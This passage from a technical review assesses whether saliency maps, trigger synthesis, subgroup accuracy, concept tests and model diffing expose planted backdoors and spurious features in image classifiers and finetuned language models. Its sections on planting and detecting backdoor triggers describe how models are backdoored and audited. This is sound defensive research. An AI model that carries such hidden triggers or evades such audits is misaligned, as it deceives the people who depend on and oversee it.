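In a second test, Denain and Steinhardt checked whether the anomaly score is highest for the images on which a faulty model misbehaves. For each model, they took 40 ordinary images and 40 that bring out the fault, such as images with the backdoor trigger or pictures of the missing class. They measured success by the AUROC, the probability that a random image that brings out the fault scores higher than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5, and with so few images anything between 0.4 and 0.6 could be chance.

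| Method | Backdoor | Missing class | Spurious feature | Blurred faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 1.00 | 0.43 to 0.69 | 0.69 to 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.94 to 0.99 | 0.46 to 0.61 | 0.42 to 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.95 to 0.99 | 0.58 to 0.81 | 0.53 to 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.96 to 1.00 | 0.40 to 0.74 | 0.51 to 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Caricatures (seven layers) | 0.37 to 0.93 | 0.32 to 0.67 | 0.39 to 0.77 | 0.28 to 0.82 |

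Guided backpropagation perfectly separated images with triggers from images without them for all six backdoored models. Caricatures had identified all six models as abnormal using ordinary images, but they mostly failed to pick out the images with triggers. A method that detects an abnormal model therefore may not find the images on which the model goes wrong.

The perfect scores are weaker evidence for the maps' usefulness than they seem, because each map explained the class that its own network predicted. On an image with a trigger, the backdoored network predicts the attacker's class and the reference models usually predict the correct one, so the maps may differ only because they explain different classes. A user could find such images without any maps by checking where the networks' predictions differ.

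### What becomes of the 2018 claim

A program detected more than half of the abnormal models by comparing their guided backpropagation maps with those of healthy networks, about as many as with integrated gradients or Grad-CAM. This contradicts the general claim that methods that fail sanity checks cannot help with debugging. Failing the randomization check did not rule out this result, since all the networks here had been trained.

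Two things limit this conclusion. First, Denain and Steinhardt did not run a randomization check on their own ResNet-50s, so it is an assumption that guided backpropagation fails on these networks, though a plausible one given its failures elsewhere. Second, finding the differences took a program, 12 healthy networks and 50 images. To Denain and Steinhardt, the guided backpropagation maps for a healthy model looked very similar to those for a model trained with class numbers in 30 percent of its images, so a person with one suspect model and no reference models might see nothing wrong.

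With the main distance measure, no method exposed a missing class or blurred faces, not even those that pass the sanity checks. A list of accuracies by class would have revealed the missing class, because the networks trained without it got none of its images right. The list would also have shown that accuracy fell most for harmonicas after training with blurred faces.

### Locating a planted trigger

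Other experiments test whether a saliency map highlights the right part of an image, rather than whether it helps identify unusual models or images. They use images that contain a backdoor trigger. The experimenter knows exactly where the trigger is, and because it causes the wrong prediction, a correct map should highlight it.

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, planted backdoors in 36 networks, 12 each of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older and shallower network. Half of the networks had one trigger, a gray square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide. The other half had eight triggers each, differing in texture, color or shape, and each trigger made the network predict a different class. Lin and colleagues computed saliency maps for 100 test images, ran an edge detector on each map and drew a box around all the edges it found. They scored each box by dividing the area it shared with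 the trigger by the total area the two covered. They also replaced the pixels inside the box with those of the original image and recorded how often this restored the correct prediction.

Averaging their scores for each type of network shows how guided backpropagation compares with the plain gradient, which passes the weight randomization check:

| Network | Average overlap, gradient | Average overlap, guided backpropagation | Models where guided backpropagation had more overlap | Models where it restored more predictions |
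|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| AlexNet | 0.53 | 0.42 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The failing method was clearly better at outlining the trigger in the two deeper networks and worse in AlexNet. The gradient was better overall at restoring the right prediction. The two scores can differ because a box drawn too large gets a low overlap but still removes the whole trigger. LIME, for example, restored every prediction for one VGG-16 model with an average overlap of only 0.18.

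On VGG-16, guided backpropagation scored 0.61 and 0.66 for overlap with 20-pixel triggers, so its maps must have been much brighter around the trigger than elsewhere. If the maps had simply traced every edge in the photograph, the box would have covered nearly the whole image. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for these networks, such a box would overlap the trigger by only 400/50,176, or less than 0.01.

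But Lin and colleagues did not include a simple baseline, and a method that favors edges can easily highlight a square with sharp edges. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) addressed both problems by comparing 16 saliency methods with an edge detector and blurring the borders of the triggers. The triggers were 64-pixel patches showing, for example, a clownfish or a green star. Casper, Li and colleagues planted them in a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, computed maps for 100 images, and correlated each map with a mask that was 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere.

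Only occlusion, which slides a blank window over the image and records how the score changes, consistently beat the edge detector. The plain gradient, LIME and three other methods did slightly better than the edge detector on average, but guided backpropagation did not. Methods that fill in an area have an advantage on this measure, because a map that marks only the outline of a patch correlates weakly with a solid mask. That may explain part of the difference from Lin and colleagues' results, since a box drawn around an outline counts as the whole area. Still, if an edge detector that doesn't use the network locates the patch as well as most saliency methods, a user has little reason to trust those methods over simply looking at the image.

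All these experiments assume that someone already has an image containing the trigger, which is realistic for a system in use because an attacker has to show the trigger to exploit it. *SentiNet*, a defense from 2020 described in the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), takes the brightest region of a saliency map and pastes it onto other images. If the model's predictions for those images change to the same wrong class, the region contains a trigger. Because the pasting test checks the region, the saliency method doesn't have to be right every time.

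This approach works only if the trigger is compact. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests on seven types of backdoor, including a slight warping of the image and a wave pattern spread across it. A bright region in a saliency map could not isolate triggers like these.

### Comparing outputs

For many of the faults in this section, the best alternative to a saliency map is a well-chosen set of test images. Measuring accuracy separately for each class reveals a missing class. To test for a suspected trigger, a user can paste it onto ordinary images and count how many predictions change, but it is difficult to think of the right trigger.

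Some tools automate the search, including *DeBackdoor* (2025), which needs no access to a network's weights. It tests triggers built from generic templates and checks the network's outputs. In most settings it outperformed several earlier detectors, including some that need the weights, but the comparison only used types of backdoor that its templates cover.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares two language models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts, taken from real chatbot conversations. Another language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and the procedure groups similar differences and summarizes each group. This can reveal a general change in behavior that nobody thought to test for, but it can reveal a backdoor only if one of the prompts contains the trigger.

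### Synthesizing inputs that expose the fault

If no existing image contains the trigger, a program can try to construct the trigger. For instance, it can start with a random patch and adjust it until pasting it onto photographs makes the network predict a given class. If that class has a backdoor, the finished patch may resemble the trigger.

Casper and colleagues tested nine methods of this kind on a ResNet-50 with 12 backdoors. Four were triggered by a patch, four by a visual style such as wood grain applied to the whole image, and four by an ordinary object such as a fork. For each method, 100 people looked at the images it produced and picked the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time, and people using the best method were right 49 percent of the time. No method helped with the style triggers. The participants had a harder task than a saliency method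 has in the localization tests, because nobody gave them an image with the trigger in it.

Later methods improved on this. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest with the same network, which also contained four secret backdoors. Two of the five entries identified all four triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. One of them, TextCAVs, measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept given as a word, without synthesizing images. It then ranks the words by the difference between the suspect network and a clean ImageNet network. This comparison matters because "fork" should affect the scores of food classes in any healthy model, but an effect on "cicada" is suspicious. These methods can now find patch and object triggers, but style triggers remain hard to find.

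Researchers can also compare two networks directly by synthesizing images. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes "controversial" sampling, which steers an image generator toward pictures on which two models disagree as much as possible. That paper uses the method to study human perception, but *DiG-IN* (2023) uses a similar generator to find differences between classifiers. Such images show a user how a suspect model differs from a reference model, even if the test set contains no images that reveal the difference.

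### Comparing the networks' internals

A user who has the weights of both the original and the altered model can compare what happens inside them. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this for 33 language models that other training had altered in a narrow way, for example by teaching them false facts about baking or by giving them risky financial advice as examples. They ran the original and the altered model on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between their internal activations $h$ in the middle layer, separately for each of the first five word positions $j$:

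$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{x}\big(h_j^{\text{altered}}(x)-h_j^{\text{original}}(x)\big)$$

They then translated $\bar\delta_j$ into related words. They also added it to the altered model's activations while the model was writing, and the model trained on baking facts began to write recipes in reply to unrelated requests.

An AI agent that saw these results and could send five prompts to both models identified the general topic of the training for 91 percent of the altered models. An agent without the results identified it for 39 percent, even with 50 prompts. The comparison revealed the topic using web texts that weren't chosen with it in mind, whereas saliency maps on ordinary images mostly failed to reveal subtle faults.

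Part of this success comes from how researchers plant such faults. When Minder and colleagues mixed the special training texts with an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents could no longer identify the topic reliably. Ordinary chat training left few or no traces. A high detection rate on models with one narrow fault may therefore not carry over to models with more varied training.

More elaborate methods learn a dictionary of internal patterns and look for those that differ between the models. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) tested one such method on ten altered language models. It outperformed other dictionary methods but only matched simpler methods that need no dictionary. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the approach to models with different architectures, where subtracting one model's activations from the other's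 would make no sense.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for backdoors using only a language model's weights. It computes a score from the weights and, much like Denain and Steinhardt, flags a model that scores higher than every clean comparison model. This rule caught every backdoor in the study, but it also flagged two clean models that had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate and scored 5 and 6 percent above the threshold. To address this, the paper recommends a normalized version of the score. Anyone who compares a suspect model with healthy ones, whether by weights, activations or saliency maps, needs healthy models that cover the harmless variation the suspect could have.

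## Finding out whether a model relies on a spurious feature

Denain and Steinhardt printed class numbers on training images as spurious features, and a program looked for them by comparing the model with a dozen normal networks. Most people who suspect such a fault have one model and a collection of images. How much a saliency map can help them depends on what they already know. A radiologist may suspect a particular hospital tag, which is easy to see and test for. An engineer who receives a finished model may not know that a tag matters, or may only have images without one. People cannot see other features, such as a slight blur in the background or the traces of a patient's sex in a chest X-ray.

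### Birds in the sky and dogs in the bamboo

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues turned their example of birds against blue sky into an experiment. They trained a small convolutional network on pictures that showed every bird against sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network could then tell pictures of only sky from pictures of only bamboo with 97 percent accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

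A correct map for this network should be bright on the background. The test used SSIM to compare the maps for 190 images with two masks. The first mask gives all the importance to the background. The second is the first multiplied by the method's map for the same background without an animal.

| Method | SSIM with first mask | SSIM with second mask |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
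| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| VarGrad | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Deconvnet | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| LRP-SPAF | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Guided backpropagation, Deconvnet and LRP-SPAF failed the weight randomization check, since their maps barely changed when the upper layers of VGG-16 were randomized. Their maps still matched the background about as well as the plain gradient's did, so failing the check made almost no difference for this fault.

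However, the experiment is a weak test of all the methods. An edge detector traces the same bamboo stalks whether or not a dog stands in front of them, so it would probably also score well on the second mask. VarGrad has the best score on the second mask and nearly the worst on the first, which suggests that the two masks measure different things. The experiment also didn't include a network that had learned to recognize birds. The maps included the background, but they might have included it just as much for such a network.

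### A known tag on an X-ray

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they tied a single class to a spurious feature, which was either a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on the images of children before puberty.

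To make sure that a model really relied on the feature, they measured its spurious score. This is the probability that the model switches to the class $j$ when someone adds the feature $c$ to an image that it had put in another class:

$$\text{spurious score}=\Pr\big[\hat y(x\text{ with }c)=j\;\big|\;\hat y(x)\neq j\big]$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted class. If a model switches to "before puberty" on 180 of 200 such X-rays after someone adds the tag, its score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85 for one of the features, and normal if it was below 0.1 for all three features and every class.

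They then used SSIM to compare maps in four ways. The ideal map is bright on the spurious feature and dark everywhere else.

| Measure | Map being judged | Compared with | A useful method scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-SSD (known spurious signal detection) | Spurious model, image with the feature | Ideal map | High |
| FAM-GT (false alarm against the ideal map) | Normal model, image with the feature | Ideal map | Low |
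| FAM (false alarm) | Normal model, image with the feature | Spurious model, same image | Low |
| CCM (cause for concern) | Spurious model, image without the feature | Normal model, same image | Low |

A high K-SSD alone doesn't show that a method is useful, because a method that always highlights tags would also score high. The fifth column of the next table therefore subtracts FAM-GT from K-SSD. The difference measures how much closer the map comes to the ideal when the model relies on the tag. All the figures except these differences come from the 2022 paper.

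| Dataset | Method | K-SSD | FAM-GT | K-SSD minus FAM-GT | FAM | CCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Hand | SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Hand | Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Hand | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Knee | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
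| Knee | SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Knee | Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Knee | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | −0.05 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Dogs | SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Dogs | Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Dogs | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

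When the model relied on the tag, guided backpropagation came closest to the ideal map in all three datasets. It also came closest when the model did not rely on the tag, so Adebayo and colleagues warn that it is more prone to false alarms. Subtracting the second similarity from the first still leaves it with the largest difference for knees and dogs, and practically level with integrated gradients for hands. For dogs, the gradient's map was closer to the ideal when the model ignored the tag than when it relied on it.

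Guided backpropagation failed the weight randomization check on the same kind of hand X-ray in 2018, but here its maps changed with what the network had learned about the tag.

### Why differences in SSIM are weak evidence

Guided backpropagation scored higher than the other three methods on nearly every measure, including those on which a high score is bad. This may be because its maps are cleaner than the noisy gradient maps, since Binder and colleagues proved that noise lowers SSIM. Its high scores therefore don't show that it is the best of the four methods.

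Subtracting two scores doesn't remove this problem. Suppose a method's map equals the ideal map for a spurious model and is a half-strength copy of it for a normal model. Suppose also that the ideal map has a variance of 0.05, the mean brightness is equal and the small constants in SSIM are negligible. SSIM is then 1.00 for the spurious model and 0.80 for the normal one, a difference of 0.20. Adding independent noise with a variance of 0.05 to both of the method's maps lowers the scores to 0.67 and 0.44 but raises the difference to 0.22. The noisy method seems more sensitive to the fault, though its maps are harder to read.

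An average difference also isn't enough to work out how often a user would be right, because that depends on how much the maps vary between images and between models.

The table does support a more modest conclusion, that a bright spot over a tag is poor evidence that the model relies on the tag, whichever of these methods produced the map. When the model ignored the tag, every method came fairly close to the ideal map, with FAM-GT above 0.4 throughout.

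### When nobody knows what to look for

CCM covers the case where an engineer has only clean images. On hand X-rays without a tag, guided backpropagation maps for spurious and normal models had an SSIM of 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.39 for the other methods. Someone looking at the guided backpropagation maps would be unlikely to notice a fault.

The other methods' lower scores are not enough to show that they would detect the spurious feature, because two normal models trained from different random weights also give different maps, and noise makes those maps even less alike. The comparison needs a baseline, which is the SSIM between the maps of two normal models. If that baseline is also about 0.37 for the gradient, its CCM of 0.37 is no evidence of a spurious feature. Adebayo and colleagues trained five models for each condition but did not report this baseline. They conclude that none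 of the methods reliably reveals an unknown spurious feature.

Denain and Steinhardt's results with printed class numbers showed that clean images can still contain a trace of the fault, at least one that a program with enough reference models can detect.

Someone who suspects a particular spurious feature can follow the advice in the 2022 paper and compute the saliency map on an image that contains the feature, for the class the feature is supposed to indicate. A map for another class, or for an image without the feature, may look normal.

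### A blur that the maps miss

All four methods failed to detect the blurred background, even when the experimenters knew about it. Their K-SSD scores were poor, ranging from 0.13 to 0.35 across the three datasets. Of the four methods, guided backpropagation scored lowest for hands (0.13) and highest for knees (0.31) and dogs (0.35).

A likely reason is that blurring removes edges. The ideal map is bright across the whole background, but methods that highlight edges leave smooth areas dark. Even a perfect map might not help much, because it would show where the evidence is but not that the evidence is the blur rather than, say, the color.

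The exact figures may be unreliable. An appendix to the paper gives guided backpropagation a score of 0.92 on blurred hand X-rays, which is hard to reconcile with 0.13. The appendix does not define the measure used, which appears to compare maps with the ideal. However, the text and the main measures both indicate that the methods have trouble with the blur.

### The photographer's watermark

The best-known success of saliency maps at finding a spurious feature seems to contradict these results. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied LRP to a classifier that recognized horses in photographs, and the maps highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark was much more common on pictures of horses than on others, so the classifier could use it instead of the horse. The classifier was an older kind of model based on Fisher vectors, which summarize the local patterns in an image, rather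 than a neural network. Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined a deep network for comparison, and it did not have this fault.

Finding such a case by hand can take a long time, because many images don't contain the feature and their maps look fine. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore also proposed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps of a whole dataset into groups. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe how it works. It first computes the similarity between each pair of maps $h_i$ and $h_j$:

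$$s_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

With $\sigma=1$, two maps have a similarity of 0.37 if their squared distance is 2, and 0.02 if it is 8. SpRAy keeps the similarities between close neighbors and sets the rest to zero, which leaves a network of connected maps. Spectral clustering, a standard method, divides this network into groups with many connections inside them and few between them. A person then looks at some examples from each group.

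In one demonstration, half of the handwritten zeros were red and all other digits were white. The saliency maps for the zeros fell into two clusters, one where the network had relied on color and one where it had relied on shape. Clustering is attractive when the fault is unknown because nobody has to name the feature in advance, but it can only separate images by differences that appear in their maps.

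### Do the maps show what the model learned or what stands out?

The watermark in the horse pictures was a spurious feature, but it was also a conspicuous pattern with sharp edges. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, designed an experiment to separate these two explanations. They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and trained convolutional networks on three versions of them:

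- In the confounded version, 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats had a translucent watermark.
- In the balanced version, half of the images in each class had it, so it carried no information about the class.
- In the third version, no image had a watermark.

The confounded networks used the watermark. Their AUROC was 0.92 on images with the same imbalance, but only 0.79 on balanced ones. The balanced networks scored about 0.89 on all three kinds of test images.

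Clark and colleagues then computed maps for the same test images with and without a watermark and measured the relative importance of the watermarked area:

$$\text{RIW}=\frac{\text{average absolute score inside the area}}{\text{average absolute score over the whole image}}$$

RIW was around 2 when the test image had a watermark and around 1 when it did not, for all three kinds of training. If the map showed what the network had learned, RIW should have been much higher for the confounded networks, but it was highest for the networks trained on images without watermarks.

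The next table shows how much of the variation in RIW each factor explains. The first column of figures covers all three kinds of training, and the second compares confounded with balanced networks.

| Method | Watermark in the test image | Confounded or balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvnet | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 67% | 3% |
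| LRP-αβ | 54% | 3% |
| Edge detector | 39% | 0% |
| The image itself | 51% | 0% |

Gradient SHAP is a relative of integrated gradients, and LRP-αβ weighs positive and negative contributions separately. For two groups of equal size, an explained share $R^2$ corresponds to a shift between the group means of

$$\delta=2\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{1-R^2}}$$

standard deviations. A share of 2 percent gives a shift of 0.29, and 3 percent gives 0.35. If the scores follow normal distributions, a user who reads RIW from one map could tell the two kinds of network apart with an accuracy of only 56 or 57 percent. The accuracy is probably higher for watermarked images alone, since the presence of the watermark causes much of the other variation. The shift was also consistent enough to be statistically significant, so a program might detect it by pooling many maps from several networks. A person who looks at a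 few heatmaps will not.

Reversing the color code left the pictures looking the same but gave dark pixels high values and bright pixels low ones. With LRP-ε and Gradient SHAP, the watermark then lowered RIW instead of raising it, and integrated gradients mostly behaved the same way. One would expect this of methods that multiply by the image, because a bright watermark now has values near zero. RIW still rose for Deconvnet and LRP-αβ, as it did for the edge detector.

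Clark and colleagues ran a similar test on 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, changing the lightness of the whole image instead of adding a watermark. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. Most methods gave the lightness values more importance in brighter images, regardless of how the network had been trained. Deconvnet, which had failed the weight randomization check on other networks, was the only method that behaved as a user would want. It gave lightness extra importance in darkened and brightened images only if the network had learned to use lightness.

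These results don't prove that the maps were wrong. A balanced network may use the watermarked pixels to subtract the watermark from the fur behind it. Such a feature is called a suppressor, and a network can depend on it even though it carries no information about the class. Watermarks also affected the networks trained without them, whose AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on balanced images. The maps could therefore correctly show that the watermark influences the calculation, even though a user would be wrong to infer that the network uses it as a shortcut. The experiment covered only one type of network and did not include guided backpropagation or Grad-CAM.

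LRP may therefore have highlighted the watermark in the horse pictures partly because it stood out. The experiment can't settle this, since it tested convolutional networks and not a Fisher vector classifier. Either way, the map was useful because it drew attention to something worth checking. The watermark's uneven distribution across the classes and the classifier's response to it together established the fault.

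### Changing the feature and watching the output

When a user suspects that a model relies on a visible feature, the most direct test is to add the feature to some images, remove it from others, and record the predictions. Adebayo and colleagues used a version of this test, the spurious score, to decide which of their models were faulty.

A test with few images can detect a model that relies heavily on the tag, but weaker reliance requires more images. Suppose a user adds the tag to 20 X-rays and calls the model faulty if at least 10 predictions switch to the suspected class. If the images are independent, this test would wrongly flag a normal model with a spurious score of 0.1, or miss a spurious model with a score of 0.85, each less than once in 10,000 times.

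Pasting the tag into an image can give a misleading result, because a network may react to any unfamiliar object. A good control is to paste a meaningless patch of the same size and contrast in the same place. If both edits push predictions toward the same class, the network is probably not responding to the tag in particular. Comparing class scores also helps, since a feature can shift them without changing the predicted class.

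Some features are hard to edit by hand, and people can't deliberately edit a feature they don't know about. Counterfactual explainers help in both cases by using an image generator to change a picture just enough to change the classifier's prediction. Delzer and Bender show two results for a network that was supposed to recognize smiles but had learned to use a watermark. In one, the generator turned the person's mouth into a smile. In the other, it left the face unchanged and made the watermark bolder, which exposed the fault without anyone having tested for watermarks.

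This approach needs a generator that produces realistic pictures, because tiny, meaningless changes can also reverse a prediction. The generator should also produce several different edits for each image, because otherwise it may change only the mouth and never the watermark.

### Accuracy by subgroup

If a feature can't be edited but someone has recorded which images contain it, the user can measure accuracy separately for each combination of class and feature. A model that relies on a hospital's typical colors will do badly on healthy tissue from the hospital that usually sends cancer samples.

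Delzer and Bender trained ResNet-18 networks on several datasets with strong spurious features. In the first four rows of the table, the feature agreed with the class in 98 percent of the training images. The last row uses an unmodified medical dataset.

| Task | Spurious feature | Validation accuracy | Average of the groups, new images | Worst group, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Background brightness | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
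| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Blond or not | Gender | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% |
| Healthy or cancerous tissue | Hospital's typical colors | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles | Follicle size | 89.3% | 72.5% | 48.1% |

The validation images had the same imbalance as the training images, so ordinary accuracy did not reveal the problem. The cancer detector seemed nearly perfect but was wrong on nine out of ten images in its worst group. No saliency map in this section shows the problem as clearly as that error rate does.

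The difficulty is getting enough images of the rare groups. In the first four datasets, each rare group had only two validation images, so its measured accuracy could only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. A model that classifies half of such a group correctly has a one in four chance of getting both images right and scoring 100 percent. Collecting even 50 images of each rare group would be more useful than refining the analysis of two images.

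### Testing concepts inside the network

A concept test asks whether a class score responds to a feature as the network represents it internally. The user collects images with and without the feature and records the activations $a$ of one layer. A simple linear classifier learns to tell the two sets apart, and its weights give a direction $v$ that stands for the concept. The sensitivity of the class score is

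$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a}\cdot v$$

With a gradient of $(2,-1)$ and a direction of $(0.8, 0.6)$, the sensitivity is $1.6-0.6=1$. The positive value means the score rises as the activations move toward the concept.

If all images with a tag show young children, the direction will partly represent young children's bones. To avoid this, Delzer and Bender find the direction using images from a single class.

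Adebayo and colleagues tested TCAV, a method of this kind, on the hand X-rays. It detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when they tested for those concepts, and it gave fewer false alarms than the saliency maps, but it did not detect reliance on the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the results for spurious and normal models were too similar to tell the models apart.

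A concept test therefore requires the user to already suspect a particular feature. A method called ACE is meant to avoid this by cutting images into segments and using the segments as concepts. In the 2022 experiments, its segmentation isolated the hospital tag in only a quarter of the examples and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

### Auditing many maps at once

Some features, like the signs of a patient's sex in an X-ray, have no clear outline that a user could recognize in a heatmap. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, present an audit for such cases, called OSCAR. It compares the maps of three networks:

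1. The test model is the one under suspicion, for example a network that detects fluid around the lungs.
2. The baseline model learns the same task from data in which the sexes are balanced.
3. The attribute model learns to predict the patient's sex.

OSCAR divides every image into the same regions, ranks the regions by their average score in each map, and takes each region's median rank over all test images. This gives one ranking for each network. If the test model uses signs of sex, its ranking should resemble the attribute model's.

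But the two rankings could also be similar because both networks look at the middle of the image. OSCAR therefore uses a partial correlation, which removes whatever each ranking shares with the baseline. If $r_{TA}$ is the correlation between test and attribute model, and $r_{TB}$ and $r_{AB}$ are their correlations with the baseline, then

$$r_{TA\cdot B}=\frac{r_{TA}-r_{TB}\,r_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TB}^2)(1-r_{AB}^2)}}$$

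Suppose $r_{TB}=0.8$ and $r_{AB}=0.6$. After controlling for the baseline, a correlation of 0.5 between the test model and the attribute model shrinks to 0.04, so the baseline explains nearly all of it. A correlation of 0.8 shrinks only to 0.67.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on celebrity photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans, mostly with Grad-CAM maps. When the training data tied sex closely to the label, the partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.97. As they added more images that broke this pattern, the correlation fell toward zero for the X-rays and became negative for the photographs. This is better evidence than a single heatmap because the correlation changed with the strength of the link between sex and label.

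OSCAR produces a map of the regions that contribute most to the correlation. Reducing the influence of those regions inside one network that recognized blond hair raised accuracy in the worst group from 21 to 75 percent. With shuffled versions of the map, accuracy stayed at 21 percent on average, so the improvement depended on which regions the map identified. For chest X-rays, the gain was small with one network, and there was none with the other.

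The OSCAR audit requires two extra networks, roughly aligned images, and a label for the suspected attribute. Anyone with that label can also measure accuracy by subgroup, which had already exposed these faults. OSCAR adds a map of where the evidence lies. Its significance test shuffles the regions as if they were independent, but neighboring regions in a coarse Grad-CAM map have similar scores, so the test probably overstates how certain the result is.

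SpRAy needs no such label, but it was unreliable in Delzer and Bender's experiments. They used it to separate images with the spurious feature from those without it, and left out its results for four of nine dataset versions, including a face dataset with a watermark, much like the case that made the method famous. For some of the other versions, they found usable clusters only after a long search for the right settings. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the feature could have done the same.

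### When the feature is missing from the image

A saliency map of a test image cannot highlight a feature that is missing from the image, even when its absence causes an error. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, put a red square in the corner of training images of sheep but not of cows. The network learned to recognize sheep by the square and often misclassified sheep without it as cows. For one such sheep, Grad-CAM highlighted the animal, as if the network had used the right part of the image and still made a mistake.

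Training-data attribution looks for the training images that most affected the prediction. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential images were of sheep with a red square. A user who sees several of these side by side has a good chance of noticing what they have in common. In Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 experiments, by contrast, the user had to start from a test image that contained the suspected feature.

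Bacha and George also computed which pixels of a training image account for its influence. They took the gradient of the influence score with respect to that image and averaged it over noisy copies, as in SmoothGrad. The map was brightest on the red square. In a separate test on small photographs, they kept only the highest-scoring 20 percent of a training image's pixels and trained the network on the result for one more step. The error measure for the related test image fell by 0.08 on average, but it rose by 0.08 when they kept random pixels instead, so the pixel scores contain some information about influence.

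The red square is also the most conspicuous thing in the picture, so Clark and colleagues' objection applies to this map too. A useful control would be a second network trained with red squares on both sheep and cows. If that network's map were just as bright on the square, the brightness would not be evidence of a shortcut. The list of influential images has less of this weakness because it compares whole images.

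### From diagnosis to repair

A diagnosis is most convincing if acting on it fixes the model. Delzer and Bender compared five repairs that build on several of these tools. Deep feature reweighting and Group DRO use subgroup labels directly. Deep feature reweighting retrains the last layer on equal numbers of examples from each group, and Group DRO gives more weight to groups with large errors. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC find the concept direction of the spurious feature and make the network less sensitive to it. The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), uses edited images. If an edit changes the network's prediction but an expert sees that the true class is the same, CFKD adds the edited image to the training set with its original label.

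The table gives the average accuracy over the groups on new images, in percent, for the same tasks as before.

| Task | No repair | Reweighting | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Tissue | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
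| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

Edited images gave the best result in six of the nine dataset versions, including some not shown here. But in a version of the tissue data with only one rare group, CFKD and RR-ClArC did not improve the average, while the other three methods raised it by about six points.

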